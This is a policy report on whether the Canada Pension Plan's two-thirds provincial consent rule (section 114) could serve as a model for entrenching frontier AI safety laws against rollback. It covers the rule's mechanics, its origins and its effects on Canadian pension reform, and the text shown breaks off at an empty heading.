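# Supermajority Consent Rules for AI Safety Law: Lessons from the Canada Pension Plan

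## The pension rule and the idea of applying it to AI

The Canada Pension Plan is a public pension for most people who work in Canada. A major change by the federal Parliament can take effect only if at least two thirds of the participating provinces, with at least two thirds of those provinces' population, first consent. Several governments now have laws meant to keep the most capable AI systems safe, and some of the companies covered by those laws would like less strict ones. Could a similar consent rule stop a legislature from quickly weakening such a law under lobbying, and what would its drawbacks be when AI capabilities change fast?

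### What the Canada Pension Plan is

The Canada Pension Plan pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits. Almost everyone between the ages of 18 and 70 who works in Canada outside Quebec and earns more than $3,500 a year pays into it, according to SendWork's *CPP Contributions in 2027* (2026), a guide for small employers. The employer deducts the worker's share from each paycheque and adds an equal amount. Quebec runs its own equivalent plan.

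Roughly 16 million people contribute to the Canada Pension Plan, according to the Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026). About six million drew benefits in 2024, according to CPP Investments' *President's Message Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* (2025). CPP Investments invests the contributions, and its fund has since grown to about $793 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *CPP Investments crosses $793 billion as fund weathers geopolitical storm*.

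The plan originally replaced about a quarter of a worker's earnings, up to a yearly ceiling. An enhancement that began in 2019 will raise that to a third, but Memorial University's *Enhancement to the Canada Pension Plan Program 2026* (2026) notes that a person must work for 40 years from that date to get the full benefit. Someone who starts a first job in 2027 is therefore relying on terms that perhaps ten later Parliaments could change.

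Both levels of government have a say because of how Canada's constitution treats pensions. Canada has a federal Parliament in Ottawa and ten provincial legislatures, and Parliament had no clear power over old age pensions until 1951. The Government of Canada's *British North America Act, 1951* (1951) amended the constitution to let Parliament make pension laws, provided they did not affect the operation of any existing or future provincial pension law. A 1964 amendment extended this power to survivors' and disability benefits. The condition still stands, in section 94A of the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*.

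So Ottawa can offer a national plan but cannot use it to override a provincial one. The encyclopedia article *Canada Pension Plan* traces the provinces' role in approving changes to this shared authority, and the federal government still calls itself and the provinces "joint stewards" of the plan. Parliament put the two-thirds formula in an ordinary statute, section 114 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan* (1985), rather than in the constitution. This matters a good deal for how firmly the rule holds.

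### Ordinary laws and protected laws

Parliament changes an ordinary statute by simple majority. The amending bill needs approval from more than half of the members voting in the House of Commons and in the Senate, and then royal assent. A later Parliament with a different majority can reverse the change the same way.

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-30* (2026), which became law on 18 June 2026, contains both kinds of change. One part extends a measure that gives certain seasonal workers extra weeks of unemployment benefit, which Parliament could do without anyone else's agreement. The next part lowers the basic pension contribution rate for workers and for employers from 4.95 to 4.75 per cent of covered earnings, starting in 2027. That part comes into force only in accordance with the provincial consent requirement.

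Entrenchment makes a law harder to change than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a three-quarters vote instead of a bare majority. The Canadian Museum of History contrasts the Canada Pension Plan, where the provinces have a veto over changes, with Old Age Security, which the federal government funds from general taxes and can change without provincial consent. In 1983 the federal government limited Old Age Security's inflation increases to six and then five per cent, but the limit did not apply to the Canada Pension Plan. The museum treats this as a sign that Old Age Security was more exposed, which is plausible, though the episode alone cannot prove that the provinces' veto made the difference. Two years later a new government announced that Old Age Security would stop rising with inflation, then gave way to pressure from senior citizens' organizations, which shows that a law without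 entrenchment can also survive if enough voters are paying attention.

A supermajority is any required share of votes or consents larger than one half. In a chamber of 100 members, 51 votes pass an ordinary bill when everyone attends, and a two-thirds requirement raises that to 67.

Under a consent rule, a change to a law takes effect only after a stated number of separate governments agree to it. Similarly, when two people own a house together, neither can sell it without the other's signature. A consent rule differs from a supermajority requirement within one legislature because a party that wins two thirds of the seats there does not also gain control of the other governments.

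A double-threshold consent rule sets two tests, one counting governments and one counting the people they represent. Similarly, an apartment building might allow a new roof only if two thirds of the owners agree and those owners hold two thirds of the floor space. The first test stops a few large owners from deciding for everyone, and the second stops many small owners from doing so.

Canada also requires supermajority provincial consent for most changes to its constitution. The general method in the *Procedure for amending Constitution of Canada* (1982) requires resolutions of both federal houses and of the legislatures of two thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population of all the provinces. The population threshold is therefore higher for changing a pension contribution than for most constitutional amendments. The pension rule is less demanding in other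 respects, since a provincial cabinet can consent to a pension change, while a constitutional amendment needs a vote of the provincial legislature.

The last term, rollback, means a repeal, delay, narrowing or override that leaves a safety rule weaker than it was. Suppose a town sets a low speed limit outside a school. The council can abolish the limit, delay it by two years, or apply it only to trucks, and a higher government can pass a law that voids all local limits. Each change lets drivers go faster, but only the first is a repeal. If a consent rule covered only repeal, governments could make the other three changes without consent.

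### What counts as an AI safety rule

In this report, AI safety law means legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models (often called frontier models) to test and secure those models and to report and disclose information about them. Examples include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and the corresponding parts of the European Union's AI Act. The term does not cover laws on copyright or faked images.

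CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine such frameworks as they stood in June 2026, among them six US state bills, the EU's code of practice and a set of voluntary company commitments. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. It found the same core in all of them. A developer must

- write a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe harms its models might cause and how it will guard against them;
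- assess each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon;
- take measures to reduce the risks it finds;
- publish the framework, usually with commercial secrets removed.

Nearly all the frameworks also require security for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Many require developers to report incidents. In California and Illinois, a developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

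The frameworks differ more over which developers they cover. Most use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under the law. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's most demanding duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. An amendment that raised a threshold tenfold could roll back the law by narrowing its coverage, releasing a company from most of its obligations without changing the wording of the duties.

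### The hope and the worry

Under ordinary law, a company that wants a duty removed has to win over one legislature at a favourable moment. Such a moment can come quickly. CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and that by 2025 the US federal government was working to stop states from regulating them. Under a consent rule, the same company would have to win over the legislature and then a series of other governments, each with its own governing party and election dates. A lobby that won over only one of them could not undo the rule. Lobbying the others would at least take longer, which would give opponents a chance to organize.

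That protection covers only what a legislature has already enacted. Early versions of the New York act required outside experts to evaluate models, and California's bill gained the same requirement partway through. CSIS reports that neither requirement survived into the final text, and that industry fiercely opposed the New York provision. A consent rule would not have saved these requirements, because they had not become law.

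The rule also depends on governments sometimes disagreeing. In the case of the 2026 cut to pension contributions, they did not, and the federal and provincial finance ministers agreed to it unanimously in April. The Canadian Union of Public Employees objected, and its *Is $133 per year worth new risks to your retirement security?* weighed the yearly saving for a worker earning $70,000 against the possible risk to the plan, but a union has no vote under the rule. This problem may be worse for AI, because the industry is concentrated and, as CSIS observes, largely the same few companies lobby lawmakers in every jurisdiction. If several governments hear the same argument from the same firms, requiring their consent is a weaker check than their number suggests.

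The opposing worry is that a law that is hard to weaken is also hard to update. Section 114 applies to any provision that "alters" benefits or contribution rates, upward or downward. An AI law with the same wording would require the same consents to tighten a testing duty as to loosen one, and even to correct a plain mistake. *What does BACA do?* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, warns that a proposed California ballot measure could hamstring the state legislature when drafting errors come to light, because the legislature could amend it only by a two-thirds vote. The state's Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sponsored the measure to change California's main environmental review law. Entrenchment benefits whoever writes the text first, so an industry could use it to lock in a weak AI law just as a safety campaign could use it to lock in a strong one.

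Slow amendment is likely to be less of a problem for pension law than for AI law. Canada's Chief Actuary reports on the plan every three years and projects its finances at least 75 years ahead, so governments usually learn of problems long before they have to act. Nobody can forecast AI that far ahead. CSIS points out that more efficient training could give small models the abilities of today's largest, in which case a fixed compute threshold would miss them. It recommends keeping thresholds open to revision. A protected law that nobody could revise in time would drift, meaning that its text would stay the same while it gradually lost its effect.

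LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, goes further in announcing an essay on the subject. It argues that the case for "radical efforts to preserve optionality" (keeping future choices open) is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. A consent rule fits awkwardly with that aim but does not wholly conflict with it, because a government that lets its reporting duties lapse also loses the option of acting on what it would have learned from the reports.

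### Whose idea it is

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the Canadian pension rule for AI law, so there is no detailed version to test. The idea is a design question that combines known parts, and related ideas do exist.

The blog post *How to tie ourselves to the mast* (2025), which is about general constitutional reform, proposes a new class of American statute, the "Persistent Charter", that would be very hard to repeal. Congress would have to pass a charter by a supermajority in several consecutive sessions, with the president signing it each time. The post suggests three fifths and three sessions as a starting point. It does not discuss AI, and its scheme gives the states no part in passing a charter. By the post's own account, the scheme would need a constitutional amendment.

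LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban certain government uses of AI by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed plan and persuade Congress to pass a law allowing it. The consent would come from another branch of the same government, and the ban would be an ordinary statute that the next Congress could repeal.

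The most similar proposal is a draft international treaty on advanced AI, posted on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article XIV, every member country must accept an amendment to the main text, which is a stricter requirement than two thirds. The treaty's secretariat can change technical definitions and methods of implementation more quickly, with a majority vote of an executive council. The drafters evidently set two procedures because they saw the same tension between protecting a rule and updating it.

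The governments that must consent under a treaty are the ones that signed it. A national AI law would have to specify which governments must consent. Canada's provinces had a strong claim to that role because they held power over pensions before Ottawa did and any of them could run its own plan. American states have passed AI laws, but the White House wants Congress to override those laws with a single federal one, known as preemption. A federal government that is trying to take states out of AI regulation has little reason to give them a veto over it, unless it needs their support to pass a law.

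## How the Canada Pension Plan consent rule works

Section 114 of the Canada Pension Plan, which is about a page long, sets out which amendments need provincial consent, how a province gives it, whose population counts and how long a change must wait.

### Which changes need consent

Under subsection 114(4) of the Government of Canada's pension statute, a provision needs provincial consent if it alters any of the following:

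- the general level of benefits;
- the classes of benefits, such as disability or survivors' benefits;
- the contribution rates;
- the formulas for calculating contributions and benefits;
- the management or operation of the plan's two accounts;
- the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act, which governs CPP Investments.

The subsection covers indirect and future effects as well as immediate ones. Suppose Parliament kept the promise to replace a third of a worker's earnings but counted fewer dollars as earnings. Pensions would eventually fall, so the change would need consent. If an AI law listed only the wording of its duties as protected, a legislature could raise the compute threshold without consent, and the duties would apply to fewer models.

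Parliament can still change anything outside the list by itself, such as the procedure for appealing a refused benefit. The list also omits section 114. That omission is relevant to whether Parliament could simply repeal the rule.

Ottawa cannot avoid the need for provincial consent by using a regulation, which the federal cabinet makes under powers granted by Parliament. After each three-yearly review of the plan's finances, the cabinet may change contribution rates by regulation, though it may not raise the employee's rate by more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Section 113.1 of the plan's statute requires the same provincial consents for these changes as for an Act. Section 115 extends the requirement to the method that the Chief Actuary uses to calculate the plan's minimum contribution rates, because a government that controlled this method could make a low rate appear adequate.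 An AI law that left its testing methods to a regulator would have a similar weakness.

Subsection 114(4.1) makes one exception to the consent rule, for default provisions. These are changes written into the law in advance that take effect automatically if governments fail to agree. If the Chief Actuary finds that the contribution rate is too low and the ministers do nothing, the rate rises by a set formula without new consent.

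### From royal assent to the final order

Parliament can pass an Act and delay when parts of it take effect, and section 114 relies on this. The provinces do not vote on the bill, which becomes law on royal assent, but the parts that need provincial consent cannot take effect before that consent is given.

Whenever Parliament alters something on the list, the amending Act is deemed to contain a clause making the change wait for provincial consent, even if the Act never mentions the provinces. Similarly, a housing law might treat every lease as including a right to heating, whatever the landlord wrote in it. A federal government therefore cannot avoid the requirement by leaving the consent clause out of a long budget bill that cuts pensions. It would at least have to write an exemption into the bill, where the opposition and the provinces could read it.

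After royal assent, the provinces consent through orders in council, which are formal cabinet decisions. The statute refers to the "lieutenant governor in council", meaning the King's representative in the province acting on the cabinet's advice. Once enough provinces have consented, the federal cabinet sets the starting day by its own order. A witness described the same sequence to the House of Commons finance committee when Parliament was preparing to enlarge the plan (openparliament.ca, 2016).

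The provinces consent to an Act that Parliament has already passed, so a province can accept it or withhold consent but cannot amend it. Any bargaining has to happen before the Act passes. Doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, because the federal cabinet may count only the provinces that have consented. Subsection 114(4) sets no deadline for consent. It also does not require the federal cabinet to act once it has the necessary consents, so a new government in Ottawa could choose not to bring an approved amendment into force.

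Subsection 114(2) adds a waiting period for changes to the general level of benefits or to contribution rates. The government must lay a notice of the intended change before Parliament, and a minister must send a copy to each province that has a vote. The change cannot start before the first day of the third year after the year of the notice, so if the government gave notice at any time in 2026, the change could start on 1 January 2029 at the earliest. The wait is between two and three years, which is long enough for several provinces to hold elections before a cut takes effect.

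### Whether Quebec has a vote

Quebec, which runs its own pension plan, has a vote under the consent rule only if it has an agreement in force with Ottawa under subsection 4(3). The rule counts only "included provinces". Section 114 defines that term to exclude the three northern territories and any province with a comprehensive plan of its own, unless that province has such an agreement. The Government of Canada's *Prescribed Province Pension Regulations* list Quebec as a province with a comprehensive plan.

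The agreement covers federal employees, whose pensions Quebec's legislature has no power over. Without an agreement, a federal customs officer in Montreal would pay into the Canada Pension Plan while the neighbours paid into Quebec's. Subsection 4(3) of the federal statute lets the two governments agree to put such workers under the Quebec plan.

The evidence that an agreement is in force is indirect but consistent. Public Works and Government Services Canada's *Change to the Québec Pension Plan Effective January 1, 1998* (1998), a federal pay directive, covered how a change in Quebec's plan affected employees working in Quebec. The 2016 committee witness put the requirement at seven of ten provinces, a total that includes Quebec. Another witness, quoted on openparliament.ca, told a committee that Quebec is included in the two-thirds count but is too small to have a veto. This witness added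 that Quebec would be excluded from approving changes made by regulation, but may only have meant that Quebec has to change its own plan separately.

Quebec therefore appears to count as an included province for as long as the agreement lasts. This is a little odd, because Quebec has a vote on a plan that most of its workers do not pay into, while the territories, whose workers do pay into it, have none. The drafters gave votes to the governments that held constitutional power over pensions, whether or not their residents depended on the plan. Anyone designing a consent rule for AI would also have to choose between giving votes to the governments with legal power over AI and giving them to the governments whose residents it affects.

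### Which provinces can block a change

A blocking group is a set of governments large enough to stop a change by withholding consent. The pension rule requires consent from at least two thirds of the ten provinces, which rounds up to seven. Any four provinces can therefore block a change, however few people live in them.

For the population test, the statute uses the Chief Statistician's estimate for 1 June of the relevant year. Statistics Canada's mid-2025 estimates are close enough to illustrate the test. The ten provinces had about 41.5 million people, so the provinces that consent must have at least 27.7 million between them. Ontario had 16.3 million and the other nine provinces had only 25.3 million, so Ontario can block any change alone.

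No other province can block a change alone. Blocking by population takes more than a third of the total, and Quebec had 22 per cent, or 9.1 million people. Quebec could block with either British Columbia (14.8 million together) or Alberta (14.1 million together), though with Alberta it would pass the threshold by only about 250,000 people. British Columbia and Alberta together had 10.7 million, which was well short, and adding Manitoba would still not be enough. If Saskatchewan joined as well, the four western provinces could block, but through the number of provinces rather than their population.

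The table compares the pension rule with the general method for amending Canada's constitution, where the population test is only half.

| Provinces withholding consent | Share of population | Pension rule | General constitutional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 39.2% | Blocks | Does not block |
| Quebec | 21.8% | Does not block | Does not block |
| Quebec and British Columbia | 35.5% | Blocks | Does not block |
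| Quebec and Alberta | 33.9% | Blocks, narrowly | Does not block |
| British Columbia and Alberta | 25.8% | Does not block | Does not block |
| Ontario and Alberta | 51.3% | Blocks | Blocks |
| The four Atlantic provinces | 6.5% | Blocks | Blocks |

Under the constitutional method, no province can block a change alone. The Canada Pension Plan rule raises the population test from half to two thirds, which lets Ontario block alone and lets Quebec block with the support of either British Columbia or Alberta. The four Atlantic provinces (Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Prince Edward Island) can block together under either rule.

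Quebec's inclusion also affects the other provinces' power. If its agreement with Ottawa lapsed, nine provinces would remain and six would have to consent. Ontario's share of the population would rise from 39 to 50 per cent. British Columbia and Alberta together would have 33.0 per cent, just short of a veto. Similarly, if an AI law let states join or leave the group of voting governments, the set of governments able to block a change would keep shifting.

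Banting (2004), in *Canada*, a study of how federalism shaped the country's welfare state, argues that Quebec also has an informal veto. Officials in Ottawa and Quebec City want to avoid the administrative and political trouble of letting their two plans drift far apart, so neither government makes a large change alone. The law doesn't require this habit, which leaves room for some differences. For example, the lower contribution rate that SendWork gives for 2027 applies only outside Quebec.

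### Where the rule came from

The rule came out of the negotiations that created the plan between 1963 and 1965. *Creating the Canada/Quebec Pension Plans* (Babich and Béland, 2007) describes how the federal Liberals returned to office in April 1963 without a majority and proposed a national plan that summer. It would have replaced 30 per cent of average earnings after a ten-year transition. A payroll tax of only 1 per cent would have funded it, with each year's contributions paying for that year's pensions.

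The two largest provinces, Quebec and Ontario, had alternatives in mind. Quebec wanted its own plan, with a large fund to invest in the provincial economy. Ontario's Conservative government preferred to regulate private pensions, and most of the insurance industry had its headquarters in the province. Banting notes that industry representatives were closely involved in Ontario's planning and joined its delegations to federal-provincial conferences.

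The federal government also wanted the provinces to agree to the constitutional amendment that would let the plan cover survivors and disabled people. In April 1964 Prime Minister Lester Pearson secretly sent two delegates to Quebec City to align the federal and Quebec plans. The two governments reached a compromise within weeks, and Quebec agreed to the amendment, which passed on 31 July.

The government introduced a new bill that November. The pension would replace 25 per cent of earnings, up from 20 per cent in a spring bill. The provinces could borrow the entire fund, which would reach $4.5 billion by the end of the transition. According to Babich and Béland, who cite the political scientist Richard Simeon, the government added the provincial veto after consulting Ontario. On this account, the veto was a concession to the province that most disliked the plan. Ontario would have to accept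 a public pension, but Ottawa could not later expand it without Ontario's consent.

Banting explains it differently. Most provinces were content to let Ottawa run the plan but wanted to keep significant control over it, so they insisted on joint decisions in return for agreeing to the constitutional amendment the plan required. The Canadian Museum of History likewise describes the amendment and the two-thirds rule as parts of one federal-provincial agreement.

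The two accounts are compatible, and the order of events fits both. The constitutional amendment passed in July and the bill containing the veto followed in November, so the veto may have fulfilled an earlier promise from Ottawa or been a separate concession to Ontario. Either way, Ottawa gave up control because it needed something only the provinces could provide.

Ontario received the strongest veto. It wanted a smaller plan, and insurers had more influence there than in any other province. The double threshold let Ontario block future increases in benefits as well as cuts. A population test in an AI law could likewise favour a large state where many AI companies are based, and that state's government might or might not want strict rules.

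The bargain did limit what business groups could achieve at the last stage. In 1965 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and the life insurers' association appeared before a joint committee of the Senate and the House of Commons and objected to almost every major part of the plan. Babich and Béland found that Parliament could not make fundamental changes by then because the plan depended on a delicate arrangement with Quebec. The bill passed the House of Commons on 29 March and received royal assent on 3 April. The insurers had more influence earlier, through Ontario, while the governments were still negotiating.

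### The 2026 contribution cut

The most recent use of the rule was to lower the contribution rate. The federal and provincial finance ministers recommended the cut in their routine review for 2025 to 2027, and the Chief Actuary's latest report supported it, according to the Parliament of Canada's summary of Bill C-30. The ministers agreed in April 2026. The government introduced the bill on 29 April, the day after its spring economic update, and the bill received royal assent seven weeks later.

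The combined worker and employer contribution to the original part of the plan was to fall from 9.9 to 9.5 per cent of covered earnings. Employers would save as much as their workers, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Legislation passes to implement measures from the Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026).

Sections 41 to 44 of the Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026 Implementation Act* (2026), formerly Bill C-30, set the new rate of 4.75 per cent each for worker and employer. They also replace the old rate with the new one in the formulas that raise the rate automatically when ministers fail to act.

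A cut that Parliament passed in June 2026 could start in January 2027 because Parliament set aside the waiting period in subsection 114(2), which would have delayed the cut until 2029. Under section 44 of the Act, subsection 114(2) does not apply to these amendments, but they still need provincial consent under subsection 114(4). Parliament removed the delay in the same bill as the cut, by the same ordinary majority.

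A rate change made by regulation after a review takes effect in the January after the three-year review period ends, which here would have been 1 January 2028. The government brought the cut forward by a year by passing an Act and setting the waiting period aside.

Parliament's 2026 waiver of the waiting period did little obvious harm, since the finance ministers had all agreed already and workers would pay less. But it removed the part of the rule that gives outsiders time to object. That time is most useful when the governments all agree, because the consent requirement is then no obstacle. Opponents such as the Canadian Union of Public Employees had seven weeks between the bill's introduction and royal assent, and after that they could only lobby provincial cabinets. An AI law that relied on a similar delay would need to list the delay among the things that governments cannot change without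 consent.

Alberta gave its consent on 3 September, 11 weeks after royal assent. The Government of Alberta's *Orders in Council* (2026) records the decision in one sentence. A cabinet can consent to a change in the pension contributions of millions of people with no debate in the legislature and very little publicity. This keeps the procedure quick, but anyone who wants to influence a province's decision has to persuade only its cabinet.

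Alberta was one of at least seven provinces whose consent the cut needed, and Ontario had to be another. By late November, the Canada Revenue Agency had released its payroll formulas for 2027, according to *New CRA Payroll Changes Effective January 1, 2027* (Sekhon, 2026). SendWork told small employers to expect a total rate of 5.75 per cent (the new 4.75 per cent plus one percentage point for the enhancement that began in 2019). Under section 114, however, the cut can take effect only by order of the federal cabinet, which may make the order only once enough provinces have consented.

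## What the rule did to pension reform in Canada

From the late 1970s to the late 1990s, federal governments in Canada cut several large social programmes to reduce their deficits. They made only small cuts to the Canada Pension Plan, and the two-thirds rule is one possible reason. Banting examines this explanation by comparing programmes that the same governments ran in the same decades under different decision rules, and calls Canada "a natural laboratory" for this comparison.

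### Programmes that Ottawa could cut alone

Ottawa alone controls unemployment insurance. In 1971 the programme began paying claimants 66 per cent of their previous wages. Parliament cut this to 60 per cent in 1978 and 57 per cent in 1993, then to 55 per cent for some workers in 1994 and 50 per cent for repeat claimants in 1996, though a larger family supplement made up the difference for some of them. By then the rate was about the same as in 1940, when the programme was created. Stricter eligibility rules also reduced the share of unemployed people who received anything. Contributions hardly fell, so the account built up a huge surplus that the federal treasury could use, whereas it had no such access to the pension fund.

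The same freedom had made unemployment insurance easy to expand. Ottawa hardly consulted the provinces on the 1971 law, which raised benefits, extended coverage to all employees and added sickness and maternity benefits.

The provinces could still lobby. Governments and members of Parliament from Atlantic Canada and Quebec fought each round of cuts and usually won easier terms for poor regions, but unemployed people in Ontario and British Columbia got no such relief.

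Health care and welfare are a more telling comparison, because the provinces had at least as much at stake in them as in pensions. The provinces ran these programmes and Ottawa paid part of the cost, but Ottawa did not need their consent to pay less. It reduced or froze its contribution in 1986, 1990 and 1995. The federal share of provincial health spending fell from 42 per cent in 1977 to 29 per cent in 2000, according to Banting's figures, which count tax room given to the provinces as well as cash. Ottawa had also promised to pay half the cost of welfare. In 1990 it limited the growth of those payments to 5 per cent a year in the three richest provinces, and after a recession Ontario reported that the federal share of its welfare costs had fallen to 28 per cent.

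The provinces were powerful governments with a strong motive to stop the cut, and they objected bitterly, but they failed because they had no legal power to block it. Their failure is better evidence for a consent rule than what happened to unemployment insurance, where the main losers were people out of work.

### The pension plan in the 1990s

In 1995 an actuarial report projected that by 2015 the Canada Pension Plan would be unable to pay full benefits unless contributions rose faster than planned. The federal and provincial governments published a paper on the options in February 1996 and held public consultations across the country that year. The Reform Party, a conservative party based in western Canada, and some think tanks wanted to replace the plan with private accounts.

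Quebec announced that it would not consider significant benefit cuts. Saskatchewan and British Columbia, both governed by the left-wing New Democratic Party, took the same position. Together, the three provinces had about two fifths of the provincial population, enough to block a change under the population test. *Stasis Amidst Change* (Béland and Myles 2003) concludes that their opposition took large cuts off the agenda.

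The governments agreed instead to raise the combined contribution rate from about 5.5 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003. They also created the investment board now called CPP Investments, so that the plan could earn more on a larger fund. Pensioners and future pensioners gave up less. The new law

- based pensions on a five-year average of the plan's earnings ceiling instead of a three-year average, which slightly lowers them;
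- tightened the rules for disability pensions;
- froze the basic exemption, the part of a year's earnings on which nobody contributes, at $3,500.

Governments did not change the retirement age. The provinces consented to freezing the exemption at $3,500 almost three decades ago, and it is still frozen. Inflation has since increased the share of earnings on which people pay contributions, without any further consent from the provinces.

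Saskatchewan and British Columbia refused to sign the final agreement, but they could not block it because the other eight provinces had more than four fifths of the population. The agreement depended on Quebec's support, which the governments got by keeping the benefit cuts small.

The new law took effect in January 1998, less than three years after the actuarial warning. Weaver's *Pension Reform in Canada* contrasts this with the United States, where Congress needs no state's consent to change Social Security, the equivalent federal pension. Canada raised its pension contributions steeply in the late 1990s, while payroll tax increases had largely been off the American agenda since the early 1980s. The consent rule evidently did not stop Canadian governments from acting on a clear, measurable problem. A long-term forecast from an actuary whose numbers they mostly accepted helped them act.

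### Old Age Security survived without the rule

The consent rule does not fully explain why some programs escaped cuts. Ottawa alone controlled both unemployment insurance and Old Age Security. It cut unemployment insurance, but most attempts to cut Old Age Security failed.

The 1985 proposal, which would have compensated pensioners only for inflation above 3 per cent, lasted about a month. Senior citizens' organizations led the opposition, but Weaver notes that Quebec's legislature voted unanimously to ask Ottawa to reconsider, and that Conservative premiers in the Maritime provinces and many business representatives also objected. The provinces had influence over a popular programme even though they had no vote on it.

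In 1989 the same federal government tried a less visible measure, taking back 15 cents of the pension for every dollar of a person's income above about $50,000. This affected only about 4 per cent of older people at first, but the threshold rose only with inflation above 3 per cent, so the measure would have affected more of them over time. Few journalists or politicians understood this, according to Béland and Myles, and the measure passed. Low inflation limited the damage, and in 2000 a later government restored full indexing.

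In 1996 the Liberal government proposed a more ambitious plan, which would merge Old Age Security with the Guaranteed Income Supplement, an extra payment for older people with low incomes, and base the new benefit on family income. A family with $50,000 a year from other sources would have lost more than $4,000. The government exempted everyone already 60, but women's organizations objected that a wife's pension would depend on her husband's income, and investment firms objected that the change would discourage saving. The finance minister withdrew the plan in 1998, when the federal deficit had gone and the cut was harder to justify.

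In 2012 Parliament, where the Conservatives had a majority, enacted a large cut to Old Age Security by scheduling the age of eligibility to rise from 65 to 67 between 2023 and 2029. The Liberals promised to cancel the increase, won the 2015 election and cancelled it before it had affected anyone. No province had a vote on either decision. The long notice period gave voters time to change the government, which suggests that a waiting period can protect a popular law even without a consent rule.

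| Programme | Could Ottawa cut it alone? | Who would lose from a cut | What happened in the 1980s and 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Yes | People out of work | Large cuts |
| Old Age Security | Yes | Most older people | Small cut for high incomes; larger proposals withdrawn |
| Canada Pension Plan | No | Most workers and pensioners | Higher contributions and small benefit trims |

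The table has no example of a programme with a consent rule and politically weak supporters. An AI safety law might well be in that position, because it would protect nearly everyone a little and few of them would notice, while the companies it regulates would follow its details closely. The closest Canadian case is the Canada Pension Plan's disability pension, which serves a much smaller group than the retirement pension. Governments tightened it in 1997 with the provinces' consent. This is only one case, and rising disability costs were part of the plan's problem, but it suggests that a consent rule protects people less when no government is eager to defend them.

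Banting agrees that the popularity of pensions also mattered. But he argues that a contributory pension offers many ways to make small technical changes that voters hardly notice and that greatly reduce benefits over the decades. Governments in the 1990s used these opportunities mainly to strengthen the plan, which he attributes partly to the need for agreement among governments. The history of Old Age Security fits his argument, since voters defeated the obvious cuts but missed the obscure one. Most of the 1997 settlement fits it too, although the frozen exemption was just the kind of quiet change he describes, and the provinces agreed to it.

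There are other explanations for the plan's stability. In *Reforming Pensions*, Banting (2006) cites both federalism and path dependence, the tendency of established programmes to persist. Replacing a public pension with private accounts requires one generation of workers to pay for current pensioners while also saving for itself, which makes privatization difficult under any decision rule.

Béland and Myles emphasize that Canada's public pensions cost fairly little, at about 5.5 per cent of national income, and that general taxes paid for about half of them. Employers therefore had less reason to campaign against high payroll taxes than employers in much of Europe. The federal government could also save money elsewhere with less political risk. It saved about $7 billion in two years by cutting transfers to the provinces for health, education and welfare, and the provinces took much of the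 blame for the reduced services. The consent rule may have diverted some cuts to these other programmes. Similarly, if companies could not weaken the testing duties in a protected AI law, they might lobby to cut the budget of the agency that enforces them.

### The expansion that failed

The rule also stopped improvements. In 1975 the Canadian Labour Congress, the main federation of unions, began campaigning to double the plan's benefits and contributions. The federal Liberals were at first sympathetic to some increase, and an advisory commission in Quebec also favoured one, but the provinces had a financial reason to refuse.

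When the plan began, workers were paying into it but few people had yet earned a pension, so the fund grew quickly. Human Resources Development Canada, the federal department then responsible for pensions, explained that the governments originally meant the surplus to grow substantially to provide loans to the provinces. A province could borrow from the fund at the rate the federal government paid on its long-term debt, which was lower than most provinces could get from investors. By 1975 the fund supplied more than 30 per cent of all provincial borrowing.

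Higher benefits would have left less money for the provinces to borrow. They might also have required the provinces to repay their existing loans, which Weaver gives as the reason they resisted benefit increases in the plan's early years. The provinces were voting on a pension plan to which they owed money. Nobody designing the rule in 1965 seems to have been troubled by this, and cheap loans had helped persuade the provinces to accept the plan.

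Ontario's Conservative government opposed any large expansion through the late 1970s and early 1980s, and could block one alone. Business groups also opposed higher contributions and preferred private pensions. The campaign for expansion lost momentum with the recession of 1982, and by the mid-1980s the governments had come to agree not to expand the plan. The changes of 1985 did little more than schedule higher contributions and let couples divide their pension credits in more circumstances.

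Researchers disagree about how much of this to attribute to the rule. Bruno Théret, a French political economist, explains the 1985 outcome by a shift in political ideas. Banting accepts that for 1985 but argues that Théret overlooks the 1970s, when expansion had its best chance and the need for provincial consent slowed it until the political climate changed. Béland and Myles add an explanation unrelated to federalism. In the 1980s Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland extended pension coverage by requiring employers to provide it. Canadian unions regarded that as second best and never pushed hard for it, so they ended up with no expansion.

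A smaller reform from the same period shows the rule's effect more clearly. In 1978 the federal government introduced a provision to stop parents' pensions from falling because they had spent years at home with young children. The provision lacked only provincial consent, but according to the Canadian War Museum, the provinces did not ratify it until five years later, in 1983, when the government applied it retroactively to 1978.

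Meanwhile, the federal government could increase the Guaranteed Income Supplement without provincial consent, and it did so repeatedly, often just before or after an election. By the mid-1980s the maximum supplement was larger than the Old Age Security pension, and almost half of older people received at least part of it. But the supplement helped only people with lower incomes, and workers on average wages had to wait another three decades for a better public pension.

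The 1997 reform gave the provinces less reason to refuse benefit increases. In November 1997, a member of Parliament proposed an amendment to restore the provinces' right to borrow at the federal rate, which they had held since 1966. In a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, the member accused the government of leaving the provinces at the mercy of speculators in New York. The amendment failed. From then on, the plan's fund was meant to earn returns for the plan, and a province had less to lose if benefits went up.

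### The expansion that passed

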